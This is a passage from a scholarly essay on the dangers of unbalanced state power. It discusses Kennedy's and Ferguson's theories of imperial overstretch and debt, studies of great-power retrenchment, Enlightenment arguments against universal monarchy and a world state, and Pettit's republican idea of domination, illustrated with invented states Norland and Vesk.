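Waltz suggests that a state without rivals might decay because it misuses its concentrated power. The idea comes from Robert Wesson's *The Imperial Order* (1967), which compares centralised empires such as Rome and imperial China with systems of competing states. Wesson argued that rulers whom nobody can check put their own ambitions before their subjects' welfare, and that their empires become oppressive, rigid and intellectually stagnant. He found more freedom and more inquiry where independent states or institutions counterbalance one another.

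Kennedy argues that rivals exhaust a leading power, while Wesson argues that a leading power decays when it has no rivals. Wesson's account therefore applies better to a state with unbalanced power, but it concerns empires whose rulers also faced little opposition at home. A dominant democracy with a free press and contested elections might escape the stagnation he describes, even if no other state could check it.

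Waltz treats Ted Robert Gurr's study of polities as support for Wesson, but Gurr (1974), in *Persistence and Change in Political Systems, 1800–1971*, measured how long countries kept the same basic form of government. France changed its form of government several times in the nineteenth century and remained a great power throughout. Gurr also did not find that concentrated power shortened a government's life. Consistently democratic and consistently autocratic systems both tended to outlast mixed ones, and democracies lasted longer than the others only in twentieth-century Europe. His study is therefore not evidence that dominant states decline.

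### Kennedy's forecast for the United States

In 1987 Kennedy judged that the United States had more obligations abroad than it could defend at the same time, and he advised its leaders to manage a slow and smooth relative decline. The New York Review of Books calls his timing exceptionally unlucky, because the world of two superpowers did end as he expected, but it ended with the Soviet Union's collapse four years later.

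Kennedy changed his mind in public. In 2002 he wrote of America's position, "Nothing has ever existed like this disparity of power", which Krauthammer, in *The Unipolar Moment Revisited*, called a classic recantation. Two years later, with American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, Kennedy told an audience in Sydney that there were growing signs of overreach. He thought the armed forces had too many expensive Cold War weapons, such as nuclear submarines, and too few soldiers (Steketee, 2004, *Paul Kennedy*). In 2009 he wrote that American power was on the wane.

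These changes do not refute Kennedy's theory, because it includes no timescale for decline. For the same reason, it is of little help in judging whether a dominant state will soon weaken. Warnings of American decline also tend to follow the mood of the time. A reviewer for ISSF (2018), a forum for scholars of international security, identified one wave of such warnings after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and another over the rise of China. The reviewer thought warnings of war with China were exaggerated and dangerous.

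Other critics dispute the claim that defence spending drags down the economy. Brooks, Wohlforth and Ikenberry argued that the many scholars who wanted the United States to give up most of its military role abroad overstated what that role cost and understated what it earned. In their view, American alliances discourage arms races in Europe and Asia, keep trade moving and give Washington leverage in economic negotiations. If so, a leading state's commitments at least partly pay for themselves, and cutting them could speed up its decline.

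American history partly supports this argument. By Ferguson's figures, defence spending averaged 6.4 per cent of national income between the Cuban missile crisis and the fall of the Berlin Wall, yet the United States outlasted the Soviet Union. The benefits of leadership are harder to measure than the costs, however, because nobody can observe how much trade there would have been without the alliances. The comparison also depends on whether one counts the invasion of Iraq as a cost of leadership or as an avoidable mistake.

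### Ferguson's rule on debt

Niall Ferguson once argued that the United States suffered from "understretch", doing less in the world than it could afford. He now thinks its debts threaten its position. He argues that any great power that spends more on debt service than on defence risks ceasing to be a great power. He calls the point at which the two are equal the Ferguson limit, after Adam Ferguson, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who warned about public borrowing. Niall Ferguson sometimes counts both interest and repayments as debt service and sometimes only interest. The difference matters because a government that replaces old bonds with new ones can make large repayments at little cost.

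A government that pays its bondholders late will have to pay more to borrow, but it can postpone building a warship with no immediate penalty. As interest takes up more of the budget, governments therefore tend to hold down military spending. Rivals notice and are more tempted to challenge the weakened power.

The United States crossed the limit in 2024, when it spent more on net interest (3.1 per cent of national income) than on defence (3.0 per cent). Ferguson, extrapolating from official projections, expects interest to reach 4.9 per cent by 2049 and defence to fall to 2.5 per cent. The Hoover Institution's *Ferguson's Law* (2026) confirms that interest still exceeds defence spending, and says that this had not happened since 1934. Both parties have added trillions to the debt (Fortune, 2026). It has passed $40 trillion, about twice what it was less than a decade earlier, according to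 *Yield surge and Treasury buyback how debt dynamics threaten American dominance*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

Whether a country can get back below the limit depends largely on interest rates and growth. In a typical year, the ratio of debt to national income changes by roughly

(interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio + primary deficit,

where the primary deficit is government borrowing before interest, as a share of national income. Suppose debt equals 120 per cent of national income. If growth exceeds the interest rate by one percentage point, the ratio falls by 1.2 points a year, provided the primary deficit is zero. If the two rates are equal, as official American projections roughly assume for the next decade, the ratio rises by the full amount of the primary deficit every year.

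Ferguson's own cases fit his rule unevenly.

| Power | Debt service and military spending | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1556–1659 | Military spending averaged 75% of outlays | Lost its predominance in Europe |
| France, 1780 | Debt 43% of spending, war department 25% | Revolution in 1789 |
| Britain, 1792 | Debt 55% of spending, army and navy 37% | Helped defeat Napoleon and led the world economy |
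| Germany, 1893–1913 | Debt service about a tenth of the military budget | Defeat and revolution in 1918 |
| United States, 1920s | Interest higher than defence spending | Became the strongest power in the world |

Spain crossed the limit briefly between 1575 and 1583, but the worst of its debt crisis came after it had lost its leading position. Interest on its long-term bonds took 52 per cent of Castile's revenue in 1667 and 87 per cent in 1687. The wars themselves seem to have done much of the damage, as Kennedy would expect. The British figures are uncertain, because another set of estimates has Britain crossing the limit only in 1790. Germany lost a world war without crossing the limit.

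Ferguson concedes much of this. He treats the limit as a warning sign and says a country can cross back, whereas The Standard describes the decline as irreversible. By his account, Britain crossed back in 1937, mainly because interest rates had fallen. After 1945 it held down interest rates and let inflation shrink its war debts. But more than 40 per cent of Britain's debt after the First World War never fell due, so higher rates did not affect it, whereas American federal debt falls due after about six years on average and the Treasury has to refinance it at the prevailing market rate.

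The United States has crossed Ferguson's limit by spending more on debt interest than on defence, but this is weak evidence of overstretch abroad. Pensions and medical care are the largest items in the federal budget, and defence takes less than half the share of national income that it took during the Cold War. Ferguson notes that a country may cross the limit without excessive debt if it wins so completely that it can cut its forces drastically. A state with unbalanced power is the most likely to be in that position.

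### The record of retrenchment

Retrenchment means reducing foreign commitments and their costs. Many scholars thought that great powers seldom do this in time, because retreat invites attack or because groups at home block it. *Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011) tests this belief on the 18 cases since 1870 that it classes as acute relative decline. A case counts if a great power's economy fell in rank among the great powers.

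In "Graceful Decline?", Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent examined 18 cases of great power decline, looking at whether the declining state reduced its military spending and personnel, relied more on allies, and kept out of armed disputes. By their count, states retrenched in at least 11 and at most 15 of the cases. Six of the 15 later regained their old rank, and none of the other three did. The faster a state was declining, the more it cut back. Democracy, bureaucracies and interest groups blocked retrenchment less often than earlier scholars had thought, which counts against extending Snyder's account of domestic coalitions to every declining power.

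The Belfer Center policy brief *Resurrecting Retrenchment* concludes that states that retrenched were markedly more successful than those that did not. The evidence that retrenchment helped states recover is weaker than this suggests. Six of the 18 states recovered, and all six were among the 15 that retrenched. If retrenchment had made no difference and six states had recovered by chance, there would still be about a 27 per cent chance that none of the other three would be among them. States that cut back may also have differed from the rest in ways that helped them recover, such as having friendlier neighbours.

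MacDonald and Parent's later book, *Twilight of the Titans* (2018), covers 16 cases. The cases start in 1870 because reliable national income figures begin then (Defense One 2018). MacDonald and Parent again find that most states cut back promptly and in proportion to their decline, because they want to stay solvent and independent.

In *The Vulnerability of Empire* (1994), Charles Kupchan explains why some great powers fail to cut back in time. He argues that leaders win support for an empire by persuading the public and the armed forces that it is vital to the nation. When the empire becomes a burden, the leaders may see that they should give some of it up, but the beliefs they spread earlier keep them from doing so. Snyder describes a similar process, but in Kupchan's version it can happen even if no narrow group profits from the empire. Kupchan thinks it is most dangerous when the homeland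 itself is vulnerable, which is when a state most needs to change course.

Britain between the wars supports both views. It cut its forces and signed naval treaties, and in 1931 pay cuts of up to 25 per cent for the lowest-paid seamen caused a mutiny at Invergordon. The force cuts and treaties would count as retrenchment by MacDonald and Parent's measures, but Britain kept nearly all its colonies and went on policing places such as Iraq, India and Palestine. Military spending fell much faster than these commitments, so by Kennedy's definition Britain was more overstretched after the cuts than before them. A study that records only the cuts will count such a case as a sensible adjustment.

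Kyle Haynes and William Thompson challenged the 2011 article in an exchange with its authors (Thompson, Haynes and colleagues 2012, in *Decline and Retrenchment*). The coding is open to doubt for several reasons. National income is only a rough measure of power, and a state can slip one place in the ranking without losing much. The number of cases fell from 18 to 16 between the article and the book, which shows that the list depends on judgement. The cases include middling as well as leading powers, and middling powers have less to give up and more practice in relying on others.

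A state nobody can balance might find cutting back easier than these states did, because it has less to fear from retreating, or harder, because it has no dangerous enemy to make the need obvious. MacDonald and Parent (2024), in *The Dynamics of US Retrenchment in the Middle East*, argued that conditions favoured an American withdrawal from the region because capable local states could take over the burden, conquest there was difficult, and few American commitments elsewhere depended on staying. They described American decline as modest by historical standards. Favourable conditions do not ensure that a government will choose to retrench, and a year later the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

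### How long overstretch takes, and who pays

Most arguments about overstretch assume that the leading state keeps making mistakes. If MacDonald and Parent are right, a sensible leading state can cut its costs and recover, so its power lasts longer. Its neighbours may benefit if it also meddles less. But they can't count on its dominance to end by itself, and giving up its most wasteful commitments may leave it with more strength for the rest.

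Fast growth could also delay a great power's decline. Ferguson thinks that without deep cuts to pensions and health programmes, only a productivity miracle could bring the United States back below his limit, and he suggests that artificial intelligence might produce one.

Even where overstretch did weaken a leading power, it did so slowly. About a century passed between Philip II's accession in 1556 and Spain's cession of territory to France in 1659. The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s, yet Britain did not leave India until 1947 or withdraw its main forces from east of Suez until 1971. Kennedy warned about the United States 39 years ago. Nearly ten presidential terms have passed since then, enough for a small risk under each government to add up to a large one.

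A state under financial strain may also become more dangerous before it becomes weaker. Ferguson points out that every great power was within his limit on the eve of the First World War. He finds it a compelling argument that Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia were readier to risk war in 1914 because the cost of the arms race was becoming intolerable at home. Cutting back can be dangerous too, and in his view Britain's low military spending in the 1930s helped persuade Hitler that he could invade Poland safely.

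The people harmed by overstretch seldom chose it. In Castile the poor paid most of the taxes, and the crown debased the copper coins they used. Nineteenth-century Britain paid interest to wealthy bondholders with taxes that fell mostly on ordinary consumption. Those taxpayers at least lived under the government that had made the commitments, whereas Indians were ruled from abroad by a government they could not vote out. When Britain, close to bankruptcy, left India in haste in 1947, hundreds of thousands of Indians died in the partition that followed.

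## Enlightenment arguments against universal monarchy and a world state

While the Spanish crown was defaulting on its debts, its enemies accused it of seeking universal monarchy, the rule of one prince or state over Europe or the whole world. Louis XIV's France later faced the same accusation. Opponents of universal monarchy made some of the earliest arguments that overwhelming power is dangerous even in good hands. They also had to answer a serious argument in its favour, that a world with one ruler would have no rival rulers to fight wars.

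### Dante's case for a single ruler

The Italian poet Dante Alighieri made that argument in the early fourteenth century in *De Monarchia*, which held that only one monarch above all the quarrelling kings and princes could bring peace. Like Waltz, he began with rulers who have no common superior. Dante reasoned that two such rulers may always come into conflict, and neither can judge the other, because an equal has no power over an equal. They therefore need a third ruler with authority over both. If that ruler also has an equal, the same problem arises again, so there must finally be a judge who has no equal.

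Dante thought a universal monarch would be a fair judge as well as a final one. He argued that greed is the worst enemy of justice, and that an ordinary prince can always be greedy because his realm borders others. The universal monarch's realm would end only at the ocean, so he would have nothing left to want. Dante concluded that he would be the best qualified of all rulers to judge.

Dante thought complete power makes its holder benign, the reverse of what structural realists believe. His reasoning applies only to complete power, because a state that dominates its neighbours without ruling them still has territory to covet. Even a universal monarch could want other things, such as his subjects' money or revenge on someone who had insulted him.

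Dante had a real office in mind. According to the outline in Liberty Fund's *Dante on Monarchy*, he argues in the rest of his book that universal rule belonged to the Romans by right and came to them directly from God, not through the Church. The idea revived in the sixteenth century with the empire of Charles V. *普世君主国观念的近代转化* (Chong, 2026) describes how two humanists, Guillaume Postel and Tommaso Campanella, then gave universal monarchy a sacred Christian mission.

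### Despotism

Louis XIV already had a great deal and still wanted more. In his *Letter to Louis XIV*, from the 1690s, the French archbishop François Fénelon blamed the misery of France on wars that Louis had begun for glory. Fénelon added that Louis had set up his own court, the Chamber of Reunion, to rule on which border lands were French, "in order to be at once both judge and party". Dante's supreme judge would be in the same position whenever his own interests were at stake, and the losing side would have no other court to turn to.

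Fénelon made the general argument in an essay on the balance of power. *Against Universal Monarchy* (2013), on the blog IR Folks from Times Past, reprints part of it in an English version of 1720. Fénelon says a rich man's neighbours have no right to stop him from getting richer, because laws and magistrates protect them from him. States have no such protection, so they may combine against a neighbour that is becoming too strong, even if its claims are lawful. He argues that even if Philip II of Spain had had a perfect legal right to England, the rest of Europe should have kept him out. But the danger must be real and pressing, and the alliance must be defensive and must not destroy the power it set out to limit.

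He allowed that an excellent prince might hold overwhelming power for a while and harm nobody, but he expected this restraint to end with that prince's reign. Later princes would be ambitious, and their courtiers' flattery and their nation's prejudices would encourage them. About three centuries later, Waltz made the same point that a moderate government cannot bind its successors. The argument assumes only a succession of ordinary rulers and does not depend on how fast messages travel.

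The English historian Edward Gibbon supplied the standard example in *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776). He thought the human race had never been happier than under the five good emperors who ruled Rome from AD 96 to 180. But that happiness depended on the character of a single ruler. The last of the five, Marcus Aurelius, left the empire to his son Commodus, who murdered senators, and no one had the authority to judge him.

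In *Reflections on Universal Monarchy in Europe*, Montesquieu traced despotism to the size of the state rather than the temptations of its ruler. He wrote the essay in 1734 but withdrew it for fear of the French censors. He argued that a large empire needs quick decisions to make up for the distances they have to travel, and that only fear will keep remote governors from neglecting their duties. One person must make the laws and keep changing them, because unexpected events multiply as a state grows. Without a despotic ruler, he thought, the empire would fall apart, as Charlemagne's did.

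Montesquieu's evidence is uneven. He claimed that the histories of Asia do not contain a single act of a free soul, which is prejudice. He also had to explain away Spain, whose possessions in Italy and Flanders kept their own laws while the crown spent immense sums there. Spain's example suggests that a ruler can hold distant lands without despotism if he leaves them their laws and pays them well enough.

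Montesquieu's argument applies even to a kind ruler, who would still have to govern by fear, but it depends on slow communications. A minister can now speak to a governor on the other side of the world in seconds, so distance no longer makes despotism necessary. It also no longer hinders a ruler who wants to be a despot.

### Decay through size

Many of the same writers expected a universal monarchy to collapse. Montesquieu thought a state should be small enough for its army to reach any border as fast as an invader could. He considered France and Spain the right size and Persia too large. Persia's scattered troops needed months to assemble, and governors who were loyal only for fear of punishment would desert once it was far away.

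The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a different reason in his 1752 essay *Of the Balance of Power*. He observed that the nobles of a huge monarchy live at court and will not serve on remote frontiers. The king therefore has to hire foreign soldiers, who have no attachment to him and will join any rebel who offers pay. Hume thought this had ruined the Roman emperors and would ruin any successor.

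The German philosopher Immanuel Kant wrote in *On Perpetual Peace* (1795) that laws lose their influence as a government's territory grows, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally sink into anarchy. He preferred a world of separate states, even though he thought such a world is always in some danger of war.

None of these arguments depends on the ruler being bad, but nearly all depend on the limits of transport and administration at the time. India now has more people than the whole world did when Kant wrote, and it governs them with elections and courts. Montesquieu's remark about unexpected events holds up better, because a government that hears of everything immediately still cannot attend to everything. But it can address that by leaving most decisions to its provinces, as India does.

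If modern administration has removed this weakness, a universal monarchy would have longer to do harm. Hume took some comfort from thinking that the downfall of such empires "never can be very distant from their establishment". Fénelon found no comfort in their collapse, because Alexander's generals did more damage dividing up his empire than he had done conquering Asia.

### Nowhere to flee

Gibbon's best-known argument against a single empire is that people who displease its ruler have nowhere to flee. In a Europe of many states, he wrote, a tyrant's victim could easily cross a border and find safety, a new living and the freedom to complain. But the Roman Empire filled the known world, and when one man came to rule it, the world became "a safe and dreary prison for his enemies". A fugitive who crossed the frontier would find only ocean, deserts, hostile tribes, or dependent kings who would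 gladly hand him back.

In the century before Gibbon wrote, Europe's division into separate states helped some people escape persecution and censorship. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in 1685, perhaps 200,000 French Protestants fled to England, the Netherlands, Prussia and elsewhere. Montesquieu published *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) in Geneva, outside the reach of the French censors.

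The possibility of leaving also protects people who stay, because a ruler who may lose his merchants, soldiers and scholars to a neighbour has a reason to treat them better. Gibbon added that the example of fellow rulers, the advice of allies and the fear of enemies restrain even a tyrant somewhat.

The argument assumes that somebody in power will at some point behave badly, or at least make a serious mistake. Even a fair court sometimes convicts an innocent person, and under a single world government that person would have nowhere else to go. The argument does not depend on slow communications, because a modern state with passports, cameras and shared police records could search for a fugitive far more thoroughly than Rome could.

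### Emulation between states

In an essay of 1742 on the rise of the arts and sciences, Hume argued that learning does best among neighbouring independent states that trade with each other. Such states improve through "emulation", the effort to equal or surpass a rival. Scholars in each state also criticise those in the others, and no single authority can settle a question for everyone. Hume contrasted this with China, where the teaching of Confucius had spread so widely through a single empire that nobody dared to oppose it. Gibbon likewise credited Europe's progress in knowledge and industry to the rivalry of its many states.

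Kant's supplement *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* contrasts the peace a despot keeps by weakening everyone else with a peace that rests on the powers' "equilibrium in liveliest competition".

Of these arguments, this one depends least on the ruler being bad. Suppose a wise and kind world government chooses the best known way to run schools and applies it everywhere. Nobody will see how a different system would have turned out, so the government's mistakes will be harder to notice. Wesson later made a similar claim, that unchecked empires stagnate. Faster communications don't weaken the argument much, although they let ideas spread so quickly that independent states may all copy the same mistake.

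But provinces, universities and firms can compete within a single state. Hume's example of China is also doubtful, because Chinese inventors developed printing and gunpowder under unified dynasties.

Rivalry between states is expensive, too. Montesquieu called the growth of armies a disease, because whenever one state enlarged its forces the others did the same and nobody gained anything. He wrote that three private people in the position of Europe's three richest powers would have nothing to live on. Hume thought Britain was right to balance against France, the dominant power, but had gone much too far. In 1697 Britain accepted peace terms that France had offered in 1692, and he blamed British vehemence for over half of its wars with France and all of its public debt.

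### Liberty at home

The remaining argument is about the citizens of the conquering state. In *The Spirit of the Laws*, Montesquieu wrote that foreign force destroys small republics and corruption from within destroys large ones. He thought that in a large republic some people grow so rich that they believe they can prosper without their country, or at its expense, and that citizens find it harder to see what the common good requires.

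Montesquieu's *Considerations* on the Romans (1734) describes how conquest undermined the republic. While Rome fought only in Italy, its soldiers were citizens who went home after each campaign. When the legions began spending years overseas, the soldiers came to depend on their general for pay and land. They became loyal to Sulla, Pompey or Caesar rather than to the republic, and Caesar eventually led his army against it.

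Fénelon saw another way that Louis's wars harmed liberty. They had ruined the kingdom, so nobles and officials could live only by the king's favour, and people seldom oppose a king they depend on for their income.

Neither account requires a bad ruler at the start. Rome's senators didn't mean to create an emperor, though it took ambitious generals to finish the process. Slow communications made Rome's problem worse by cutting the legions off from the city for years, but they matter much less to Fénelon's account, since any government can tax its people into dependence to pay for a war.

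Montesquieu's remedy was a federation of small republics that keep their own governments and join together for defence. This could give citizens the safety of a large state without its corruption, provided the federal government doesn't become too strong.

### Kant's hesitation over a world republic

Kant opposed universal monarchy but saw a case for world government by consent. In the same essay he wrote that reason requires states to give up their lawless freedom, as individuals did when they formed states, and to join a growing state that would eventually include every nation. But he thought states did not want this, so he accepted a "negative surrogate" for a world republic, a voluntary league that prevents war but cannot force its members to obey.

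Scholars disagree about what Kant meant. On the usual reading, he ultimately wanted only a league. Many commentators then accuse him of contradicting himself, because he elsewhere attacks people who lower a moral standard to suit what is practical. A few argue that his position logically commits him to a federation with the power to enforce its laws. Kleingeld (2006), in *Kant's Theory of Peace*, thinks he wanted both and saw the league as the only acceptable route to the federation.

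Kleingeld explains this by a difference between people and states. People without a government lose no political freedom when others make them join one, because they had no laws of their own. The citizens of an existing state do have laws, and an outside power that forces them into a federation overrides their right to govern themselves, even if they live under a despot and the federation is just. Kleingeld compares this to a government that rescues a woman from an abusive husband and then marries her to a kinder man without asking her.

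Kleingeld's reading removes the contradiction and fits the many passages in which Kant hopes for a worldwide constitution. On this reading, Kant objected to universal monarchy largely because a single superpower would absorb other states without their consent. His worry about size remains, however. He later wrote that a state of states would eventually grow too large to protect all its members, so humanity could only approach perpetual peace. That worry applies to a voluntary federation too, though modern administration has done more to reduce it than his other worries.

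### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

The American political scientist Alexander Wendt went further than Kant. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), he defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence and argues that one will eventually exist. He reasons that people and groups want others to recognise them as equals and will fight for recognition if refused it. In an anarchy of states, these struggles can lead to war, and wars become more destructive as weapons improve. States therefore first accept one another's right to exist, then stop settling disputes by force, then agree to defend one another, and finally hand decisions about force to a common authority. Each earlier arrangement is unstable because it leaves somebody without recognition or protection.

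By this reasoning, conquest could not produce a lasting world state, because the conquered would still lack recognition and would go on fighting for it. A lasting world state would need its members' acceptance, and it could leave them their own languages, cultures and local governments. That answers much of Kant's objection to universal monarchy.

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected to Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable, because people choose how to act and may choose otherwise. Events since then support him, at least on timing. Britain left the European Union in 2020, after nearly half a century in the closest thing to a voluntary federation of states that Europe has had. Wendt can reply that his theory allows long setbacks, but if it allows setbacks of any length, it is very hard to test.

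A world state that began legitimately would not be guaranteed to govern well later, as Fénelon's argument about successors implies, and Gibbon's fugitive would still have nowhere to flee. *Introduction to World State Futures* contrasts the two main expectations. Danilo Zolo feared that a world state would degenerate into universal despotism, while David Held thought it could be democratic.

### A dominant state is not a world state

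A world state would have legal authority over everyone, and everyone would be its subject or citizen. A dominant state is merely stronger than the rest. Other countries keep their own laws, armies and governments, but the dominant state doesn't owe their people a vote, courts or protection. Some cases fall in between. In *Global State Formation in the 21st Century*, Shaw (2015) recalls that his 2000 book described the United States, its allies and the international bodies they largely control as a "Western state conglomerate", the contradictory beginnings of a global state.

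The difference decides which of the old arguments apply to a dominant state.

| Argument | How far it applies to a state that dominates others without ruling them |
|---|---|
| Despotism | Fénelon's version applies fully. Montesquieu's does not, because the state has no distant provinces to govern |
| Decay through size | Only to the cost of distant wars and bases |
| Nowhere to flee | Only if other countries are afraid to shelter fugitives |
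| Emulation | Only if the state holds its competitors back |
| Liberty at home | Fully, if the state fights long wars abroad |

Fénelon's argument applies best because he was writing about a dominant state. Louis XIV did not rule the Dutch or the Germans, but he could attack them and then decide for himself whether he had been right. Hume adds that the Greek cities turned against whichever city was leading them, "however moderate in the exercise of its authority". He also noticed that Rome was the great exception, conquering the Mediterranean without ever facing a general alliance.

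Gibbon's argument also applies, to a lesser degree, when one state is dominant but does not rule everywhere, because a dissident's safety from that state depends on finding a country that can defy it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret American files, found refuge in Russia, a nuclear power that the United States could not coerce. After a rumour that he was on the Bolivian president's plane, several European governments reportedly refused to let it through their airspace, and it had to land in Vienna.

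A dominant state might also help bring about peace. Kant hoped that a powerful and enlightened people would form a republic, which he expected to be slow to go to war, and that other states would join it in a league. He had revolutionary France in mind. French armies did spread republics across Europe, but Kleingeld notes that many of the peoples they claimed to liberate resisted them. In the late 1790s Kant reportedly still hoped that Napoleon would bring perpetual peace, but Napoleon crowned himself emperor in December 1804, ten months after Kant's death.

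## Whether power that is never abused still wrongs those subject to it

Fénelon distrusted a good prince's dominance because of the princes who would come after him. Most other arguments against unbalanced power also predict some later harm, such as a foolish war. They give little reason to object to a dominant state that never does any harm. Suppose that Norland, the invented naval power, had never closed the ports of the small island republic of Vesk and never would. The islanders would not lose a day's fishing, but some political philosophers think they would still have something to complain about.

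### The kindly master

A standard example is a slave with a kindly master, who never beats him, lets him come and go as he pleases, and will stay kind for the rest of their lives. Most people feel that the slave is not free, because he does everything by his master's permission. But many people think of freedom as non-interference, meaning that you are free as long as nobody gets in your way, and by that standard nothing is yet wrong with his position.

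The historian Quentin Skinner, in *Liberty before Liberalism* (1998), and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived an older idea of freedom that explains this reaction. The Romans contrasted the free person with the slave, who lived under a master's power even if the master used it gently. Philosophers call the modern version freedom as non-domination and its supporters republicans, though Daniel Deudney uses "republican" for a theory of how states stay secure.

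Pettit (2026) holds in *Domination and Subordination* that someone dominates you in a choice if they have the power to interfere in it more or less at will. They might remove an option, penalize it, deceive you about it or make a credible threat. In his example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets her say what she likes at election time. Pettit says she has latitude but not liberty.

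Pettit thinks people are protected well enough, even if not completely, when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Law usually has to provide this protection, but social norms or the prospect of ostracism can sometimes stop the rich from using their power. Domination therefore comes in degrees, and even a very strong state might dominate nobody if it would suffer enough for interfering.

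### From persons to peoples

Pettit applied the idea to states in "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010), where he proposed that peoples with representative governments should seek non-domination in their dealings with one another. He restated the argument in *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016), writing that a benevolent colonial government might protect its subjects from one another very well, but they would still be unfree, because only its goodwill keeps it serving them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies the same standard to a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor. A self-governing people escapes this kind of domination, but a foreign power may still be able to override its decisions with troops, sanctions or exclusion from international bodies.

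No state can be free to do whatever it likes, any more than a citizen can. Pettit therefore limits the claim to "sovereign liberties", the choices that every people could make at the same time without harming the others. Norland dominates Vesk if it could decide, with little loss to itself, who may use Vesk's harbours, but not just because it could stop Vesk from seizing a neighbour's fishing grounds.

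Vesk governs itself because Norland lets it. Its ministers know this, so they may drop plans Norland would dislike before Norland hears of them. If Norland changed its mind about Vesk's independence, the islanders could protest, but no court or ally could stop Norland.

Finland's behaviour during the Cold War shows how far a weaker state may adjust before a stronger one forces it to. The Soviet Union did not attack Finland again after 1944, and the Finns kept their elections and their market economy. But in 1947 Finland declined to join the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe, because Moscow objected, and for decades its politicians and newspapers were careful about criticising the Soviet Union. Pettit would test such a relationship by asking whether the two countries' representatives can speak frankly to each other, with neither sounding like a supplicant or a master.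 Finland's relations with Moscow would do badly on this test. However, the Soviet Union was hardly benign, and the Finns had recently lost two wars to it, so they had more reason to be careful than the neighbours of a benign power would.

Denmark's relationship with the United States is closer to that of a slave with a kindly master. For decades few Danes had any reason to fear their main ally. When Trump declined to rule out taking Greenland by force, American power over Denmark was no greater than it had been the month before. Pettit thinks people can be dominated without knowing it. By his reasoning, if the prospect of breaking up NATO would not have deterred the United States, the Danes had been dominated all along.

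It is less obvious that anyone is wronged when a government, rather than a person, has to defer to another government. Pettit agrees that dominating a corporate body is not bad in itself, but he thinks it matters because citizens who control their own state lose some of that control if outsiders can overrule it. If Vesk's fishing law has to suit Norland, for example, Norland partly determines the law the islanders live under.

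This argument works best for democracies. If a dictator ruled Vesk, the islanders would have little control for Norland to take away. *The Domination of States* (2016) challenges Pettit's view that only representative states have a valid claim against outside domination. One reason to doubt his view is that Norland's power over the dictator would give the islanders no control and would only add a second master.

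### Kant on injury without action

Waltz quotes Kant, who seems to go further than Pettit. Kant wrote that a weaker country may suffer "lesion", an old legal word for injury, merely because its neighbour is more powerful, "prior to any action at all". He added that in a state of nature, where no common law binds the two countries, the weaker one would be justified in attacking.

The remark is partly about danger, since it comes from a passage on threats in Kant's *The Science of Right*. Kant says there that a state can threaten another by arming or simply by growing formidably strong as it acquires territory, and he then derives a right to a balance of power. But the injury he has in mind does not require a hostile neighbour. He had written in *On Perpetual Peace* that someone who shares no law with me injures me just by being near me, because I have no assurance of what he will do. A neighbour's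 kindness cannot give me that assurance.

Kant's conclusion that the weaker country may attack is much harder to accept. If Vesk managed to sink Norland's fleet in a surprise attack, it would kill thousands of sailors to remove a power that had never hurt anyone. Even Fénelon allowed only defensive alliances. Kant's remark is more persuasive as a reason for states to put themselves under a common law, which is what he wanted.

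### Whether domination is everywhere

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit answers in his 2026 paper, object that if being at the mercy of someone's will makes you unfree, nobody could ever be free. Any large enough group of your neighbours could combine and overpower you, and whether they do depends on their will. The police cannot solve the problem, because they could combine against you too.

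Pettit replies that having power over you is different from possibly acquiring it. Strangers who have never thought of acting together do not yet have joint power to use. But suppose you walk into a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows the others would back him if he told you to get out. They already dominate you, even if they let you drink your coffee in peace.

Pettit's reply works especially well for dominant states. Fifty countries could in principle band together and conquer Switzerland, but no such coalition exists. Norland already has a government that can make decisions and knows what its navy can do.

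The members of a voluntary alliance already have a common organisation through which they could act together against one of them. NATO, for example, has a council, a joint command and war plans. But it decides by consensus, so even the smallest member can block a decision aimed at itself. This rule does not bind the United States when it acts alone, so the other members remain exposed to its power.

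The objection does point to a limit on what republicans can say about unbalanced power in particular. Large states dominated small neighbours long before there was a single great power, and the Soviet Union dominated Poland while the United States balanced it. A rival makes a small country freer only if it would come to that country's aid. A coalition formed to balance a dominant state might also dominate its own smaller members.

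### Whether probability is what matters

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend the idea that only interference reduces freedom. They hold that how free people are depends on how likely others are to prevent them from acting. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could easily rule a nearby community but dislikes the idea and goes to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the community has lost almost no freedom, because the giant will almost certainly leave its people alone. *Being Free, Feeling Free*, an essay on race, gender and domination, includes a similar objection, that someone could interfere with us even under the rule of law, so the mere possibility of interference cannot be what makes people unfree.

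Carter and Kramer can also explain much of what is wrong with slavery. Real masters are seldom reliably kind, and a slave may have to flatter his master to keep him kind. Their theory also considers which actions a person can combine. A slave may be able to speak his mind or keep his comfortable room, but not both. Similarly, Finland could not both accept American aid and stay on good terms with Moscow. So the caution of weaker states counts as a loss of freedom on this view too. Power leaves freedom intact only if it changes nobody's behaviour and will almost certainly never be used.

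Republican theorists take probability into account. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, want institutions to make non-domination as probable as possible. Pettit adds that when somebody already has power over you, you have two reasons for concern. One is the chance that they will use it. The other is that you are in their power, which remains a reason for concern however small that chance is.

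The case of the slave is weaker support for this second reason than it seems. Pettit himself quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl, who says that the wrongness of slavery is "heavily overdetermined", meaning that slavery is wrong for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. The master owns the slave, could sell him and ranks above him in law. Kramer's giant has only strength, and far fewer people feel that his neighbours are unfree. A dominant state, like the giant, has no legal title over other countries, but it is more like the master in that it deals with them every day and they have to think about what it wants.

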